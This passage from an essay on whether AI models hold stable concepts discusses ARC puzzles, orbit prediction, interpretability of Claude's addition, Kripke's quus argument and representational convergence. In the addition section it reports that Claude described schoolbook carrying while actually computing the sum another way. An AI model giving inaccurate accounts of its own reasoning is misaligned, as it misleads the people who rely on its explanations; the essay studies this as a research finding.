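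The models' rules matched the grids the models produced in over 90% of cases, but the rules also varied from one attempt to the next. When each model tried 48 of the problems three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. Similarly, the 8-year-old in Johannesburg sorted the blocks correctly and then couldn't repeat it. A single rule from a model is therefore weak evidence of a stable concept, even if it is the intended rule and matches the model's grid.

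### The same puzzles as pictures

When the models received pictures instead of digits and couldn't run code, o3's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 5.6%, and Claude and Gemini got about 5% of the problems right. When they could run code, o3 reached 29.2%, but the other two stayed below 7%.

With pictures and code, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. o3 stated it for 40% of the problems, and Gemini did so for 23.5%, although Gemini produced the right grid for only 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly in the wrong place. Like the models that defined a haiku and then miscounted its syllables, they could state a rule that they couldn't carry out, here often because they misread the grid. Judging the models only by their finished grids would therefore overestimate how often they found the intended rule from text and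 underestimate how often they found it from pictures.

The digits don't explain all the shortcuts. With pictures, 19% of o3's correct answers still came with an unintended rule that fitted the examples, almost the same share as with text. But o3 often used code to analyse the pictures and may have turned them back into numbers.

### What higher scores leave open

Scores on these puzzles have risen quickly. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that GPT-4 had solved 25% of ConceptARC in an earlier study, compared with 91% for people. (The 73% in the table counts only people's first attempts.) OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model of that name scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the current name for Chollet's original benchmark.

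The scoring compares only the finished grids, so a score this high rules out shortcuts that often give wrong answers on the test grids, but not one that gives the right answers there, as Claude's rule for the pile of shapes did. To find such a shortcut, an experimenter has to change something that the intended rule ignores.

Beger and colleagues tried this by replacing every digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1, while keeping the puzzles and their solutions the same. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77% and 81% with digits to 63% and 67% with symbols. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. The researchers suspect that training had fitted the model too closely to digits. The model may also split up a row of punctuation marks less conveniently than a row of digits, which would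 make the puzzles harder to read without revealing anything about the model's rules. Either way, success on about one in six of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles it could solve with digits depended on the choice of symbols, which was supposed to be arbitrary.

Another approach is to test each rule more often. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If the model had always either known the rule or not, these two percentages would be about the same. If it had a 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. It seems to have found the right rule for some puzzles, and for many others something that worked on only some of the grids. Careless errors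 may explain part of the shortfall, since one wrong cell makes a whole grid wrong.

The new puzzles also show why Vygotsky's precaution matters for models. The language models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC but only 31% on the new puzzles. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so some of the models may have been trained on them. The new puzzles may also be harder, and the researchers suggest that those involving counting are.

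Sometimes a learner only needs more examples. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each, it solved all ten in 58%. Three examples fit many wrong rules, as they did for the simulated learner of "grandma".

Mondorf and colleagues also examined how Qwen3.5-27B represents the puzzles internally. They compared the model's pattern of activity on one puzzle with its patterns on two others, one with the same label and one with a different label, and checked which was closer. By chance, the puzzle with the same label would be closer half the time. At the layer where the effect was strongest, it was closer 73% of the time when the labels were operations, such as recolouring or removing, and 64.5% of the time when they were the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside".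 The model therefore groups puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by the designers' intended idea. This is a sensible way to group them, and people might do the same if asked. The researchers also haven't shown that the model uses these patterns when it solves a puzzle.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Agreement about answers can hide a different way of generalising even when the task involves no words. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force between the planet and the sun,

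F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same force also explains things that Kepler's rules don't mention, such as why apples fall. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

A network was trained on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. It was then trained further to predict the force on a planet, using the correct force at 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

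In a larger test with thousands of solar systems, a computer program searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities did much better, and the program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions every time.

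Vafa and colleagues largely avoided the objection that they had given the network an impossible task. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so nobody could work out the mass, and hence the force, from positions alone. For our solar system, the researchers therefore scaled the forces on each planet so that its mass made no difference, and in the larger test they revealed the force at two points on each orbit. A fairer objection is that the simple method received the relevant quantities directly, while the network had to extract them from a list of positions.

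The network's predictions of the planets' positions match Newton's, but it doesn't make the further inferences that Newton's law allows. It could still have learned a different general principle. Kepler's laws predict the same positions without using the concept of force, so a student who knew only those laws would also do badly on questions about force. Vafa and colleagues think the network relies on separate rules of thumb for different cases rather than a single principle.

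Their experiments with Othello suggest what such rules might track. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always produced legal ones. When the researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct one. The network had recovered as much of the position as continuing the list required. This result is closer to what Wallis says about chess than the earlier Othello findings were. A network can contain information about the whole board and still make little use of it when learning a new task.

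Language models have read Newton's law many times, so Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of their answers were poor. But the instructions called the force values "outcomes" and never mentioned force. A physics student given the same unexplained numbers might not think of gravity either, but would know how to work out the rest if told what they were. An obvious next experiment is to tell the models.

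## Addition: the same answers from a different computation

Vafa and colleagues could tell from their network's poor answers about force that it hadn't learned Newton's law. When a model's answers are correct, researchers have to look inside it to find out how it reached them. Addition is a good subject for this because people agree on the answers and schools teach an explicit method for getting them.

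### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. The researchers work at Anthropic, which released this small model in 2024. The units of a language model are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute for part of the model from 30 million artificial units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers followed which features activated which others and drew a diagram of the steps to an answer. They then suppressed or replaced features in the original model to see whether its output changed as they expected from the diagram.

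For 36 + 59, the diagram has two parallel paths. On one path, the model estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other path, the model works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. It then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The model's method works whenever its estimate is off by less than five, since numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. A pupil using the schoolbook method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Both the pupil and the model rely on a memorised table of one-digit sums, but the model uses an estimate instead of carrying the 1.

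When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. But in this conversation they found the same features behind the answer as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums in a different way. In the grid puzzles, the rule a model stated usually matched the grid it produced. The method Claude stated also gives the right answer, but Claude didn't use it.

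Another Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), may help explain the mismatch. It uses a technique called the Jacobian lens to find which internal representations a model is ready to put into words. The researchers report that a model can name these representations and use them as steps in silent reasoning, but that much of its other processing isn't available in this way. If the two paths for addition belong to that other processing, asking the model won't reveal them. Similarly, someone who knows that 6 + 9 is 15 can't say how her brain retrieves it.

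Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from diagrams like this one for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they presented the successes. Even in those cases, the diagrams capture a small part of what the model does.

### Plus and quus

Suppose an experimenter couldn't look inside and had only a list of Claude's sums. Saul Kripke argued in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* that no such list could show that someone means addition by "plus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out his example, in which you have never added numbers above a certain size. Say that you have never added a number of 57 or more. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, which Kripke calls quus:

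x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

| Problem | Addition | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

All your past sums fit quus as well as they fit addition. If you meant quus, the right answer to the last problem is 5, and answering 125 is a mistake.

Claude's answer to 36 + 59 rules out this version of quus, which would have given 5 because 59 is over the limit. It doesn't rule out a version with the limit at 100. Lindsey and colleagues recorded how features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Even if the model answered every one correctly, its answers would still fit the version with the limit at 100.

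Kripke's sceptic asks which fact about you makes it true that you meant addition, not how you will answer next time. She lets you remember everything you have done and cite any fact about your behaviour or your mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews the candidates Kripke considered. One is that you learned a general rule, such as putting two heaps together and counting them. But you have counted only so many heaps, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" as well. Another is that you are disposed to give the sum of any two numbers. But some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, and the sceptic can define quus to differ from addition only for those numbers.

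You might also compare yourself to a machine that adds. But machines break down, and to tell a breakdown from a correct result, we seem to need to know already which function the machine computes. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* disputes this, defending the usual definition of what a physical system computes and arguing that it isn't circular.

### What looking inside can settle

If Claude computed quus with a limit of 100, some mechanism in it would have to detect larger numbers and switch the answer to 5. Researchers could search for that mechanism without asking Claude to add numbers above the limit. They might miss it, since their diagrams of the model's computation are incomplete, but internal evidence can count against a function like quus even when all the answers so far fit it.

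A known mechanism can also help predict mistakes. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) examines how models choose the first digit of a sum, which they have to write before the others. In both 142 + 255 and 147 + 255, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9. But the first sum is 397 and the second is 402, so the first digit depends on the last digits. The paper proposes that models look only one digit ahead, which isn't far enough here. A model that did this would get the first digit right in 97% of sums of two numbers but only 88% of sums of four. The proposal accounts well for how the accuracy of two models, Mistral and Gemma, falls as they add more numbers.

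Suppose a language model begins its answer to 147 + 255 with a 3 instead of a 4. We say that it has added wrongly, but Kripke's sceptic can say that it has correctly computed a different function, in which each carry depends only on the next digit along. The model's mechanism explains why it wrote a 3, but we call the 3 a mistake because we take "+" to mean addition. Internal evidence therefore helps us predict what a model will do with new sums, but it doesn't settle the sceptic's question about which answer would be correct. A complete map of a person's brain wouldn't settle it either, so the sceptic's argument gives us no reason to credit people with the concept of addition and deny it to models.

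In Kripke's own solution, a community may say that someone means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, object that this standard is too generous to models, because other people keep correcting a speaker, whereas a model's test answers are compared only with a fixed record of past judgements. That is true of a benchmark, but less true of a chatbot whose users correct it.

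Barman and colleagues also gave models an explicit rule for addition. The rule was to add the last digits and the carried digit, write down the result, and repeat with the remaining digits until none were left. The models had to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers, but only 39 with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 82 to 0.

The researchers take such failures as a sign that models have not mastered rules of this kind. But someone who follows the rule and occasionally slips will also do worse on longer sums. If Qwen's chance of slipping were the same for each digit, its 90% accuracy with five digits would fall to 0.9⁷, or about 48%, with 35 digits. Its actual accuracy was 39%, which isn't far below that. By the same calculation, Llama's accuracy would fall from 82% to about 25%, so a constant chance of slipping doesn't explain its complete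 failure.

Qwen got 90 five-digit sums right, but it wrote down the steps correctly for only 24 of them. In the other 66, the written steps didn't apply the rule correctly, which checking only the sums would not have shown.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour. Running it on every point produces the picture, so a person can see everything the network does within the frame at a glance, which nobody can do with a language model.

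The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, the visitor chose the ones she liked, and a program varied the networks that had drawn them. The second network had the same arrangement of units, but its connections started with random strengths, known as weights. The researchers then trained it in the conventional way until its picture looked identical to the original.

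Each unit's activity over all the points is also a picture, so the researchers could see how both networks built up the skull. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right sides mirror each other from an early layer on, and different units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, the layers are an irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final picture.

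The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and the picture still looked like a skull. In the copy, changing a weight produced meaningless distortions and almost always broke the symmetry. The researchers chose which examples to show, but they also published the rest. They also checked whether the disorder came from looking at an unhelpful combination of the copy's units, and it remained in the other combinations they tried.

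Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation "fractured", because the network stores separately what it could have stored once, and "entangled", because changing one thing disturbs others. They ask whether this matters if the picture is right. Varying a weight is relevant to learning, because networks learn by changing their weights, but it produces a slightly different network and so doesn't test how the original responds to a new case. A version of the correction test would train both networks on a new left half of the skull and check what happens to the right half. If the Picbreeder network uses the same weights for both sides, the right half should tend to change too. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent when we only observe them and differ when we intervene.

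Both networks would also accept positions outside the frame, where the copy was not trained to match the original. Even identical pictures therefore show only that the networks agree on positions inside the frame.

It is less clear that language models resemble the copy. Kumar and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but said in all three trials that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10. They conclude that it used different procedures for stationery and poultry. But a single procedure could produce the same error if something about the animals gave it the wrong numbers to add. GPT-4 does not make this mistake. They note that this could mean it has one general procedure, or only that it has enough separate ones to cover the common cases. They also accept that a network trained on a great many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetrical.

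### Signs that models reuse a mechanism

Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude adds 36 and 59 as evidence of fractured organisation, but other findings in that study give reasons to doubt this. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In an astronomical table, it was active where an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45.

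This part of Claude's arithmetic isn't limited to one kind of text. In a list of references, the feature was active after volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model predicted 1998.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, reuses its arithmetic even more widely. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the model answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The same 28 units help with this addition whether the question is about months or plain numbers.

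Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that the model represents a number by its remainders when divided by several other numbers. For 6 + 8, it separately computes that the answer leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and 4 when divided by 5 or by 10. The researchers changed the month the model gave by changing this mechanism's output, but only by making the signals many times stronger than normal. They call their account compelling but incomplete.

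Other models seem to add in related ways. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that some layers mainly approximate the size of the answer while others mainly compute remainders, such as whether it is even or odd. This resembles Claude's two paths, because the last digit of a number is its remainder after division by 10. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes three models that place numbers on a spiral and combine them with the Clock algorithm. These may be different mechanisms or partly different descriptions of the same one.

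Lindsey and colleagues also found features shared between languages. They asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three questions, though only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English question, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language, though they had to make the new features six times as active as normal. Features in the first and last layers depended much more on the language.

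These results suggest that Claude doesn't have an entirely separate concept of smallness for each language, but they don't show that it organises the concept as a person does.

### Do different models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) argue that different models' internal representations are becoming more alike. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in more similar ways. They suggest that models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality.

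Similarity scores can be misleading, because large networks may score highly by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this. The usual method is to pair the items in one model with those in the other at random, then measure how similar the two models still appear. According to a summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the rise in similarity with model size in measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. Larger models still matched more closely in which items are near neighbours, but not in how near those neighbours are. For example, two models might both put wolves and foxes nearest to dogs, while one puts wolves much nearer than the other does.

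Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the increase. The correction adjusts the highest score found over many layers, and they show that this adjustment can make a trend disappear. They conclude that whether models converge in their overall arrangement is still an open question.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similarity between models may be a spurious correlation unless something fixes what a representation is about. It argues that researchers therefore also need to study how a system uses its representations in its tasks.

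Llama represents the months in a circle, but it finds the month six months after another by general addition, not by moving six places round the circle. Another model could have the same circle and count along it, so similar representations don't guarantee similar computations. Convergence among models also wouldn't show convergence with people. In the free association tests, models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

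### Does a different mechanism make a different concept?

Vygotsky held that a mother and child can think of the same dog through different intellectual operations, and that the word "dog" then means something different to each of them. On this view, Claude and a pupil who both get 95 for the same sum may have different concepts of addition because they reach the answer differently.

Functionalists identify a mental state by its causes, its effects and how it combines with other states. Putnam defended this view in the 1960s, before his work on Twin Earth. On this view, very different mechanisms can realise the same concept. An abacus and an electronic calculator both add, although one uses beads and the other binary digits. Similarly, someone who finds 36 + 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1 has the same concept of addition as someone who carries the 1. Otherwise, people would change concepts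 whenever they found a quicker method.

Vygotsky could accept this example. In *Thinking and Speech*, he observes that any number can be expressed in endless ways, such as 1 as 1,000,000 minus 999,999. He thought that people become freer to move between such expressions as their concepts develop. By a different operation he meant a different way of generalising, such as connecting triangles by their likeness instead of by a principle. For addition, the corresponding question is whether the model uses one principle for all numbers or different methods for different cases.

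Only one of Claude's two paths for addition works for numbers of any length. The path for the last digit does, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added. The path for the estimate uses features for particular ranges, such as numbers near 36, and would need others for every new range. If Claude used the same two paths for much longer numbers, without writing out any steps, we would expect its last digits to stay correct while some of the others went wrong, a pattern we wouldn't see in a pupil who carried carefully.

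For a functionalist, an internal difference matters if it changes what someone would judge in new cases or what she would learn from a correction. The woman who adds 60 and takes away 1 will agree with her neighbour about every sum, apart from slips, but a model that looks only one digit ahead will give different answers to some sums. The two networks that draw the skull produce the same picture, but if further training affects them differently, a functionalist has reason to distinguish between them.

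Evidence from inside a model is therefore still useful to a functionalist, because it shows which cases to test. In random sums of two three-digit numbers, the tens digits add up to 9 only about one time in ten. Someone who suspects that a model looks one digit ahead can test such a sum right away, such as 147 + 255.

If two mechanisms would respond in the same way to any new sum, correction or further training, the functionalist will say that they realise one concept. A strict reader of Vygotsky could still count two concepts because the operations differ, but she would then have to explain why the woman and her neighbour don't also have two different concepts.
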